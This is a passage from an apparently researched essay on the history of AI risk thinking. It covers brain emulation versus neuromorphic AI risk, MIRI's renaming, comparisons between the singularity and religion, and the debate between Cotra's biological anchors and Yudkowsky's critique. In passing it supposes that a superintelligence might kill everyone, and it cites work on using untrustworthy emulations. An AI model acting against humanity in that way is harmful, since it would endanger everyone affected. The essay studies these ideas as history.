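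The readers also disagreed about what safety researchers would gain from emulation. They might have 50 to 150 years to work on the problem before emulation arrived, and afterwards emulated researchers running at high speed could do thousands of years of thinking. One participant objected that researchers trying to build AI without regard for safety would speed up just as much, so safety researchers would gain an advantage only if they controlled more of the emulations. The other replied that a group that already dominated emulation would have no urgent need for AI and could wait. Their dispute depends on who would own the computers, which can't be determined from neuroscience.

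### When would a push pay off?

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 0.3 if emulation comes first, 0.6 if the push produces neuromorphic AI instead, and 0.5 if nobody pushes. Let *p* be the probability that a push leads to emulation first. The risk with a push is then:

0.3*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 − 0.3*p*

This is below 0.5 only if *p* is greater than one third. In general, if *E*, *N* and *B* are the risks with emulation, with neuromorphic AI and without a push, and *B* lies between the other two, a push pays off when:

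*p* > (*N* − *B*)/(*N* − *E*)

The threshold moves a long way when the inputs change. All the figures below are invented too:

| Assumption | Emulation first | Neuromorphic AI first | No push | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Neuromorphic AI is more dangerous | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 60% |
| The world is in more danger without a push | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 17% |
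| A push leaves less time to prepare | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A second transition adds a further risk of 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 63% |

In the last row, the world survives both transitions with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves a risk of 0.44. If the second transition carried a risk of 0.3 instead, the total would be 0.51, and a push would not reduce the total risk even if it were certain to produce emulation.

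Pessimism about ordinary AI lowers the threshold, because neuromorphic AI can then add less risk. The 2011 group put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14 per cent if AI designed from scratch came first. If the risk without a push is therefore 0.86, and we assume a risk of 0.7 with emulation and 0.9 with neuromorphic AI, a push reduces the overall risk if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of producing emulation first. To recommend against a push, a group this pessimistic must have thought that emulation would rarely come first, or that it would be little safer.

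The calculation leaves out a third possibility, that ordinary AI arrives first despite the push for emulation. In that case, the push would do little good or harm. This now looks like the most probable result because emulation has progressed much less than deep learning, as Saad (2025) observes.

### Would emulation research really help AI?

Some supporters of emulation reject the claim that it would speed up other AI. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Anders Sandberg and Carboncopies founder Randal Koene concluded that emulation research might not help AI researchers very much. As Hanson had also argued, a team can copy a brain without working out the algorithms it uses. The main advances in AI have so far come from outside emulation research, which fits this view.

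A finished human emulation would need far more information than today's simulations of worms and flies, and some of that information might reveal how the brain learns. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that it is hard to imagine such information not being dangerous. The post makes an exception for the case where another group has already discovered the brain's key algorithms but has not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project could then add little to the danger, and racing to finish it might be worthwhile.

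*Digital people could make AI safer* agrees that neuroscience is probably harmful when it merely speeds up AI, but favours accelerating emulation so that it arrives before human-level AI. One advantage would be that emulated people are much cheaper to consult than biological ones, so developers could ask them for far more judgements.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, were also more favourable to emulation than Bostrom. They thought it would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also tentatively favoured open research. Publishing the technology openly would make it safer if owners could keep the machines that run emulations secure, but might make it more dangerous if attackers could always break in. Their argument addresses the worry about a sudden takeoff better than the worry about neuromorphic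 AI, since open publication would also give neuromorphic engineers whatever they could use.

### Studying the brain for the sake of safety

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute in California, argues that people may build brain-like AI whether or not anyone encourages them, and that if this is likely enough, somebody should work out in advance how to make it safe. In the new version of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, he describes the brain as running a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented. In model-based reinforcement learning, a system builds a model of the world and uses it to plan actions that will earn reward.

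Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns, which includes the cortex, and evolved parts that supply reflexes and rewards, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The reward system makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. He argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this system. The programmers of a brain-like AGI would also have to write some reward function. If researchers knew which innate rewards make people care about one another, they might be able to give a machine something similar.

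This led Byrnes to support detailed brain mapping in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He expected wiring diagrams to reveal more about the reward system than about the brain's learning algorithms, and so to help safety more than capability. A reviewer of the post added that an AI might study an emulation to infer human values even if the emulation ran too slowly for any other use.

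Byrnes's proposal is more specific than a general hope that brain-like machines will be humane, and it gives neuroscientists something definite to look for. But it depends on two things they have yet to show: that mapping would reveal the rewards without revealing much about learning, and that similar rewards would produce similar motives in a machine with a different body and upbringing. Some people are cruel even though they share most of their innate drives with everyone else.

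Patrick Mineault and colleagues made a broader case in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024). They pointed out that humans can cooperate, explore the world fairly safely and cope with new kinds of situations. Their proposals include training AI systems on recordings of brain activity, imitating the brain's architecture, and using neuroscientists' methods to study the inner workings of artificial networks. Bostrom's objection mostly doesn't apply to the last proposal, which helps people understand AI that already exists. It applies much more to imitating the brain's architecture, since a design that makes a system more robust may also make it more capable.

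### How much did the worry change?

The worry influenced what people wrote. In the LessWrong discussion of the 2011 workshop, one participant said that the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy and published almost none of it, but that much of the work would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book. Benjamin Hilton's *Whole brain emulation* (2022), written for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, expressed similar caution about speeding up emulation but favoured research on how to govern it.

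There is much less evidence that this concern changed what anyone funded. A donor who had pledged $250 to the worm simulation project asked whether to give more in *OpenWorm and differential technological development*, a LessWrong discussion from May 2014. Hanson had argued for better cell models, preferably at the expense of faster computers, but the donor had then remembered the argument about neuromorphic AI and was no longer sure. The project's coordinator replied that cell models would also help medicine and that the results would be public. Muehlhauser said the answers were still unclear, and another participant recommended giving to causes whose benefits more obviously outweighed their risks. Larger funders may have reasoned the same way in private, but a decision not to fund something often leaves no public record.

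Similar reasoning did lead one participant in the discussion of the 2011 workshop to mostly stop working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. That work seemed to help the makers of unsafe AI as much as those trying to make AI safe.

Emulation research continued within the same circle. In May 2023, Sandberg, still at the Future of Humanity Institute, chaired a meeting in Oxford with Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports emerging technologies (Foresight Institute, *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, 2023). In *Advancing Safe AI*, the institute presents emulation as a possible way to understand human nature well enough to align AI with it. Most brain research had other sponsors. One participant in the OpenWorm discussion contrasted that project with the US government's BRAIN Initiative, which they valued at $3 billion.

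## Did reputation and institutions help push the singularity literature aside?

The worry about neuromorphic AI gave the AI risk communities a reason to be careful about promoting brain research, but it doesn't explain why they also moved away from the word "singularity". The Singularity Institute sold its conference in 2012 and changed its name in 2013, and Bostrom avoided the word in his 2014 book. One possible explanation is that people who wanted academics and donors to take them seriously kept their distance from a literature that critics compared to a religion.

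### The conference and the name

The institute founded the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, according to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*. Each year, about 25 speakers spent two days covering subjects from AI to brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the conference. The organization, which Kurzweil co-founded in 2008, teaches entrepreneurs about fast-moving technologies.

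In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), director Luke Muehlhauser presented the sale as part of a larger change. He wrote that after twelve years spent largely on building a movement, the institute could say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds would go into a fund for a team working on "Friendly AI", meaning AI whose goals are good for people. The institute also agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with Singularity University.

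MIRI announced its new name on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers in its market research had said they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They had also warned that an organization's activities can change, so its name should be very general, like those of the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute. MIRI's mission was still to ensure that "the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society".

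Some readers suspected that the institute only wanted to lose an embarrassing name. The sale explains why it needed a new name, but not why it chose such a bland one. By its own account, the institute wanted to hire researchers and picked a name they would not mind having on their CVs, which supports the social explanation for that choice.

But the institute was open about its interest in the brain. In the same December newsletter, it publicized a reply by its media director, Michael Anissimov, to the biologist P. Z. Myers, who had written of whole brain emulation, "It won't work. It can't." Anissimov answered that Myers had refuted only the scanning of a living brain with existing technology. The newsletter also advertised Carl Shulman's talk on whether people could use untrustworthy brain emulations to make trustworthy ones, and new or improved wiki entries on "Singularity" and "Singularitarianism".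 The institute also planned to help produce some later Summits.

The institute did revise its history, though, by telling newsletter readers that it had argued since its founding in 2000 that self-improving AI was a danger to humanity. Its original aim had been to build such an AI as fast as possible, and a new supporter who relied on the newsletter would not have learned that.

### "The Rapture for nerds"

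The best-known insult to the singularity is "the Rapture for nerds", which the SF Encyclopedia attributes to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). The Rapture is the moment when, some Christians believe, God will take the faithful up to heaven.

Vinge anticipated the comparison with religion. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters wake in the far future to find that civilization has vanished, probably because of a singularity. Vinge wrote in the afterword that it was "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious interest in such events was rising as the year 2000 approached, just when he saw objective evidence of a real one. Adam Becker quotes the afterword in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of *More Everything Forever* (2025).

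Critics later compared belief in the singularity to religion. *The “Rapture” and the “Singularity” Have Much in Common*, an article in the religious magazine First Things, said that believers in either event expect it at a specific moment, have faith in things they cannot see, and hope to defeat death. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, written around 2014, called the singularity "a secular, SF-based belief system". It also mocked believers for borrowing jargon such as "neuromorphic systems" from brain research, and added that "anyone who claims to understand biological intelligence is a fool, or a liar".

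Enthusiasts answered the comparison to religion in different ways. Matthew Bailey insisted in *H+ Magazine* that the singularity was "NOT a Religion!". Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agreed, but thought it was compatible with religious views. When the novelist William Gibson spoke of a "Geek Rapture", a writer came close to conceding his point in Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, replying that the singularity was atheist because people would use science to gain powers greater than those they had imagined for God.

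A better reply is that a resemblance to religion does not make a forecast false. An astronomer who calculates when an asteroid will hit the Earth also gives a date for the end of the world. A forecast should be judged by the reasoning behind it, and the critics had a mixed record on that. *Popular Science* was right to recall failed predictions, such as Herbert Simon's claim in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years. But it also quoted Ramez Naam saying that engineers were only building better specialized systems. That argument has failed, because a single language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems.

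The comparison to religion fits Kurzweil better than it fits the AI risk communities. He expects people to live as long as they want, and Becker reports that Kurzweil has kept 50 boxes of his dead father's belongings in the hope that an AI will one day re-create him. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that a superintelligence might well kill everyone. According to Becker, Kurzweil's most contentious claim among his intellectual successors is that such machines will respect people. They therefore had a reason to keep their distance from him apart from any ridicule he attracted. That distance did not protect them from the comparison, since religions also predict doom.

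### Why Bostrom avoided the word

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) avoided the term "singularity" because people had used it in many different senses, as Yudkowsky had complained in 2007, and because it had acquired "an unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He kept the more precise term "intelligence explosion".

The remark about connotations is the clearest statement by a leading figure that the word's reputation was a problem. But Bostrom also had doubts about the evidence. He described Robin Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. Bostrom placed little weight on this pattern and said the case for taking machine superintelligence seriously "need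 not rely on curve-fitting exercises". He therefore had a reason to play down Kurzweil's curves that was separate from the word's reputation.

Bostrom was also aware that reputations affect forecasts. He called two decades "a sweet spot" for predicting radical change because it is soon enough to attract attention but distant enough for readers to imagine the necessary breakthroughs. It may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong. This is a shrewd explanation of why AI so often seemed twenty years away, but it does not fit Kurzweil, who predicted in 1999 that AI was thirty years away and has repeated the date ever since.

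Bostrom turned to surveys of experts for dates. A survey is easier to defend in an academic book than one author's calculation, because the respondents are specialists and the author doesn't have to take a side. But it is not necessarily more accurate, and Bostrom warned that the samples were small and possibly biased, and that such opinions are inherently unreliable.

He avoided the word "singularity" and wrote very little about Kurzweil, but the book covers brain-based routes to AI in detail.

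### Academic respect and money

The researchers these groups hoped to win over had their own reasons for caution. Bostrom recalled that by the end of the 1980s, after a series of disappointments, investors avoided anything labelled "artificial intelligence" and even academics disliked the term. He quoted Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, who complained that concern for "respectability" had a "stultifying effect" on some of his colleagues and steered them away from human-level AI. If they associated with an organization that had "singularity" in its name, they risked a reputation that their field had only recently recovered.

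Academics could still use the word "singularity", however. The philosopher David Chalmers published a long paper on the singularity in 2010 and called the argument for it "one that we should take seriously". Kurzweil had not become an outcast in industry either. Google co-founder Larry Page personally invited him to become a director of engineering at the company in 2012, the same year the institute sold the Summit.

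Timelines Wiki reports that people credit Muehlhauser, who ran the institute from 2011 to 2015, with making it more professional and improving its reputation with donors. In winter 2012 it hoped to raise $230,000, half of it from donors who had promised to match other people's gifts. By July 2022 the institute had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had reached $336 million by September 2025, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025).

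Open Philanthropy, the groups' largest funder, commissioned Carlsmith's 2020 report, which is a more careful version of Moravec's calculation. This is evidence against the idea that the groups dropped brain-based timelines to please their funders.

The move towards universities was also incomplete. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, escaping academia's baggage but perhaps losing some of its strengths. The institute's choices fit this description. In November 2012 it brought four people, including Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, to its office for a week of mathematics on Friendly AI. It estimated that their results would be worth one to three papers "if published".

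### Which came first?

The timing suggests that a need for respectability did not lead Yudkowsky to attack brain-based forecasts. He published *Artificial Addition* in 2007 and *Failure by Analogy* in 2008, when the institute was still running the Summit, an annual conference it had founded with Kurzweil. The institute was changing its image at about the time it sold the Summit, at least four years after those essays. Yudkowsky had disowned his own brain-based forecast before he wrote them.

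The changes of name and ownership therefore could not have caused his arguments. Neither could large grants from Open Philanthropy, which did not yet exist.

The ridicule is harder to rule out as a cause, because it began earlier. But MacLeod's novel came out two years before the institute opened, and the founders still put "singularity" in its name. Either they had not heard the joke or they did not mind it. If mockery drove them away later, it must have become more damaging by then, which is plausible for an institute that had begun to recruit professional researchers.

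Comparing the groups also counts against the social explanation. The Future of Humanity Institute, at Oxford University, had an academic reputation to protect, while Yudkowsky had no university post. If people had to drop brain-based approaches to AI to be respectable, the institute should have dropped them first. Instead, its researchers Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap for brain emulation in 2008, the same year as Yudkowsky's *Failure by Analogy*.

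Reputation could still have affected which arguments survived. Someone who became interested in AI risk after 2014 would probably have started with *Superintelligence*, an Oxford University Press book whose author set the singularity aside in its opening pages. That reader might never have read Moravec or Kurzweil, and so would not have needed a reason to reject them. Yudkowsky's reasons for changing his mind can't explain why thousands of people who never held the earlier view did not take it up. Counting how often the communities' papers and reading lists cited Moravec and Kurzweil before and after 2013 would test reputation's effect better than the order of a few events.

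### Was it a break or a rebranding?

Historians and sociologists have mostly asked how much today's AI safety movement owes to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. They have less often asked whether reputation and institutions helped push the singularity literature aside.

Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group whose mailing list introduced many people to the subject in the 1990s. Becker notes that Bostrom was active on the list as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Journalists still linked him to transhumanism after he changed his vocabulary. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile in *The New Yorker* that followed *Superintelligence*, describes the book as a response to ideas he encountered when he became a transhumanist.

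In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American writings from the 1960s onwards about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology and superintelligence, and placed them in the political debates of their time. She found three pictures of the future, which she called Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. They draw on different liberal ideas about what drives history, including the unlimited freedom of the individual, the market's ability to organize knowledge, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. If she is right, transhumanism was never a single doctrine, and the AI risk communities could keep some of its ideas, such as an interest in the very long term, without believing in Kurzweil's curves.

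*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how the present community sustains itself, by analysing four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It argues that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", which shares moral values and ways of producing knowledge, and that recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, take a job at an AI company and then read safety papers on the same forums. This plausibly explains how favoured arguments spread and neglected ones disappear. But it describes the community after it had formed, and it would apply equally well to a community that favoured brain-based forecasts.

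The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the strongest case for continuity. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In their 2024 paper, introduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They also argue that people building AGI use the language of safety to avoid accountability.

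In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman goes further and calls effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". On this account, the movement's leaders made transhumanism acceptable partly by turning its optimism into a concern with safety and existential risk.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. The question is reasonable because the label covers both Kurzweil, who welcomes superintelligence, and Yudkowsky, who expects it to be lethal by default. It can therefore describe a shared ancestry, but it cannot predict whether the people it covers think anyone should build superintelligence.

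The order of events is also a problem for Gleiberman's argument. Yudkowsky saw AI as a danger by about 2003, but effective altruism did not get its name until 2011. Concern about AI safety therefore cannot have started as that movement's strategy, although effective altruism's leaders may have found it useful later.

All of this is compatible with a real change in how people forecast AI. Someone can still hope for a posthuman future after deciding that counting neurons is a poor way to predict when it will arrive. Yudkowsky did roughly that. Gebru and Torres describe a continuity of people and values, so even if they are right, the arguments against brain-based forecasts could have been sincere.

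### The word returns

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In January 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote on his social network X that "we have entered the Singularity".

Altman and Musk's use of "singularity" fits the idea that the word had been a liability mainly for people who needed approval. An institute trying to raise $230,000 had to care whether researchers found its name embarrassing, whereas the head of a leading AI company does not. But Altman and Musk had not given up the word for the sake of respectability, so their use of it shows little about why the institute and Bostrom did.

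Altman also uses "singularity" loosely. An event horizon in Vinge's sense would rule out forecasts, but Altman predicted systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027. He wrote figuratively that the industry was building "a brain for the world", but he based his dates on the progress of existing AI systems, not on an estimate of how much computing a brain does.

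## Do brain comparisons predict when human-level AI will arrive?

In September 2020, five years before the word "singularity" returned, two researchers at Open Philanthropy revived Moravec's practice of using the brain to predict when AI will arrive. Joseph Carlsmith published a report estimating how much computing a brain does. Ajeya Cotra's report used brain estimates of this kind to forecast when a company could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy.

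### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith thought 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain, given the right software, but his range was wide. One of his four methods adds up the work of the brain's parts. Suppose the brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each receives between 0.1 and 1 signals per second on average, and a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal. The lowest and highest totals are:

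10<sup>14</sup> × 0.1 × 1 = 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s

10<sup>15</sup> × 1 × 100 = 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

Carlsmith also scaled up from parts of the brain that engineers can partly imitate, as Moravec had done with the retina, and looked at how much information the brain's cells pass to one another. His last method used the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. Given that limit, a brain running on 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. Carlsmith thought it less than 10 per cent likely that matching the brain would take more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

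Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> and Kurzweil's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> both fall between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup>, so after two more decades of neuroscience, a careful reviewer still could not say which was more accurate.

### Cotra's anchors

Cotra wanted to predict when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined this change more precisely as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

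Moravec had asked how much computing power it takes to run a finished mind, whereas Cotra asked how much computation it takes to create one, because developers now have to train a network before they can use it. She did not know, so she weighted several guesses from biology.

The simplest guess is that training an AI takes as much computation as a human brain does while growing up. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so on Carlsmith's middle estimate this "lifetime anchor" is:

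10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. If the lifetime anchor were right, training transformative AI would have taken only about three times as much. Cotra gave this anchor little weight.

The other extreme is the computation that evolution used to produce the human brain, which Cotra put at about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's report, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the figure as 10<sup>45</sup>. He also confirmed that nematode worms are so numerous that the calculation can ignore every other animal.

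Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes, based on the computation needed to train an artificial network about as large as a brain. According to figures Yudkowsky later quoted from her report, such a network would do about 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP per second of experience and need about 10<sup>13</sup> training examples. The total computation then depends on how much experience each example requires. A network that learns to predict the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run a company might get it only after a year.

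| What training resembles | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> |
| Brain-sized network, one second per example | 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> × 1 | 10<sup>29</sup> |
| The same, one hour per example | 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> × 3,600 | 4 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| The same, one year per example | 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>13</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> |
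| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first | 10<sup>41</sup> |

Cotra used a spread of values around each anchor, and another anchor based on the size of the human genome.

To turn these amounts into dates, she forecast how much computation developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of GDP.

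Alexander (2022) writes in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra's 169-page report put the chance of transformative AI at 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a participant with some inside knowledge recalled that Open Philanthropy as a whole expected AI in about 30 years at the time. Only Cotra's report gave that estimate. Another of the organisation's reports gave a much later date, and a third gave a much earlier one.

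### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, mainly because she changed her view of what the AI had to be able to do, which had nothing to do with brains. She had originally imagined an AI that could do almost any job a remote worker can do, especially in science. By 2022 she thought an AI that could automate most AI research would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to get from that AI to an AI scientist, and the AI speeds them up tenfold, the AI scientist arrives a year later. She also thought that the AI that automates research would not need to learn new skills as quickly as people do, so developers could train it on short tasks, which are cheaper.

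Cotra's new forecast gave a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. Readers noticed that the chance rose by almost four percentage points a year up to 2040 and by only one a year after that. Cotra answered that spending on AI was growing very fast from a low base and could not do so for long, so progress would slow if the boom did not produce transformative AI. The forecast therefore depended heavily on how much investors would spend.

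Another exchange exposed a problem with using the brain's size. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a network with *N* connections grows in proportion to *N*<sup>0.8</sup>. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that, to get the best results from a given amount of computation, developers should increase data in proportion to *N* itself. Cotra took this as a reason to expect AI slightly later, since a brain-sized network would need more data. This puzzled a reader, because the researchers had found a way to train good networks with less computation, which should bring AI closer.

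The two disagreed because one held network size fixed and the other held ability fixed. The discovery makes it more expensive to train a network the size of a brain, but cheaper to reach a given level of ability. Since developers want ability and don't care whether their network is as large as a brain, the reader had the stronger argument.

### "The trick that never works"

Yudkowsky had criticized brain-based dates in 2007 and 2008, and he returned to the subject in response to Cotra's report. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, Yudkowsky (2021) imagined arguing with Moravec in 1988, someone in about 2006 who estimated how much computation evolution had used, and Open Philanthropy in 2020.

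Yudkowsky argued that the date human-level AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these. He compared the problem to his joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if that were exactly true, nobody could calculate when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

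Yudkowsky compared computation with energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky argued that the same is true of computation, and that matching the brain's computation seems more sensible than matching its power use only because people know less about how the brain computes.

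Matching the brain on a single quantity is probably not enough, but some quantities are better guides than others. Power use is a poor guide. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, drew about 150,000 watts, thousands of times as much as a brain, and could do little besides arithmetic. Computation has tracked ability much better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined the results of 38 tests into a single scale and found that the abilities of AI models rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of their training computation. A forecaster still needs to know where a human would fall on that line, which can't be worked out from the brain's FLOP/s.

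Yudkowsky also thought that biological estimates of the computation needed to create AI were predictably too high. Around 2006 somebody calculated that evolution had used about 10<sup>43</sup> operations to produce the human brain. Yudkowsky thought this figure was absurdly high for AI, because engineers were bound to find a method that needed less computation than repeating evolution. By his reckoning, gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, had already cut the figure by ten orders of magnitude. He expected new methods to cut it further, towards the amount needed to run a single brain.

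Yudkowsky imagined Open Philanthropy replying that Cotra had already allowed for better algorithms, and he tested her allowance on the past. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a task every two to three years, they cut it about 50-fold between 2006 and 2021. Researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should then have been able to match the AI of 2021. But in 2006 researchers could not usefully train networks with many layers. The leading entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models, because nobody knew how to use that much computing power to make one better model.

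This is his strongest point. A steady rate of improvement describes how much cheaper it becomes to do something people can already do, rather than the discovery of methods that make something possible for the first time.

Other parts of the essay have aged less well. Yudkowsky mocked Cotra's median for being 30 years away, like so many AI forecasts, but her next median was only 18 years away. He also suspected that progress from scaling up GPT-3's design alone would level off at about the ability people then expected of GPT-4. Developers have since gone far beyond that with transformers, but they did more than scale up GPT-3's design. They also added reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering.

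Near the end, the imagined Open Philanthropy points out that Yudkowsky is being inconsistent when he calls Cotra's estimate both worthless and too late. If her method of building AI would work, her date is a rough upper limit, since any better method can only bring AI sooner. If it might not work, her date could be too early. Yudkowsky admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He learns almost nothing from the calculation, and he expects AI well before 2050 for other reasons.

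He then argued that being unsure is not a reason to move towards a later, more spread-out forecast. A forecast with a median 50,000 years from now implies almost 99 per cent confidence that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, even though it looks modest because it spreads the probability so widely.

### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary Moravec says that *Mind Children* projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". This failed prediction is the essay's main historical example, but the real Moravec didn't make it.

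In the comments under the essay, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called this a probable misreading and quoted its apparent source, a forecast Moravec made about hardware. Moravec predicted that, if the trend continued, supercomputers costing $10 million would be powerful enough for a humanlike machine before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 would be by 2030. Another commenter pointed to a heading on page 68 of *Mind Children*, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which would mean 2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, looked through the book and concluded that even this heading referred to the power of personal computers. He also found a passage in which Moravec seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by about 2038.

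Earlier in the discussion, Yudkowsky had suggested that Moravec may have improved his argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing his first prediction start to look less likely. But Christiano and Kokotajlo were quoting the 1988 book, and none of the passages they found predicts human-level AI for 2010. The 2010 date is for supercomputers, and the only date given for machines that surpass people is about 2038.

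Yudkowsky said Moravec "just about nailed" the hardware forecast because a supercomputer with the necessary speed arrived in 2008. But the Virginia Tech cluster had already reached that speed by 2004.

Better examples of failure include Moravec's suggestion in 1978 that human-level machines might start to appear within ten years. Yudkowsky himself had written in 1999 that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to go far beyond human intelligence was 2020, and he quotes this against himself in the essay. The method had therefore produced bad dates, but when Yudkowsky said that it never works, the dates in the best-known forecasts based on it, Moravec's later one and Kurzweil's for 2029, had not yet arrived.

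### A limit rather than a date

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote that most of Yudkowsky's criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra did not make. Karnofsky did not expect developers to build transformative AI by training a brain-sized network in the way she described, and he did not treat her result as his whole view of when AI would arrive.

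In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he explained how he used the report and accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard. In his reading, Cotra identified a brute-force method that would probably work and calculated when somebody could afford it. Anyone who thought AI was centuries away would have to explain why the method would fail, but the calculation was compatible with other reasons for expecting AI sooner.

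A reader of Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that many well-informed people assume AI can't arrive before computers match the brain, and that they expect this to take until 2100 or later. The reader said a careful estimate that puts the date around 2050 can change their minds, even if it can't help them choose between 2030 and 2040.

This is a good defence of the calculation, but not of how people used the result. A median of 2050 looks like a best guess, and Cotra said the report's probabilities roughly matched her overall view at the time. The upper limit also holds only if the brute-force method would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. His doubts now look weaker, because networks kept improving with size for years after he wrote.

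Yudkowsky also did not offer a method with a better record. He declined to give a median year and recommended planning for no more than two years' warning. That may be wise for someone deciding what to do about the danger, but a funder choosing between training students for ten years and paying for emergency work today still needs some idea of the odds.

### How much of the progress comes from hardware?

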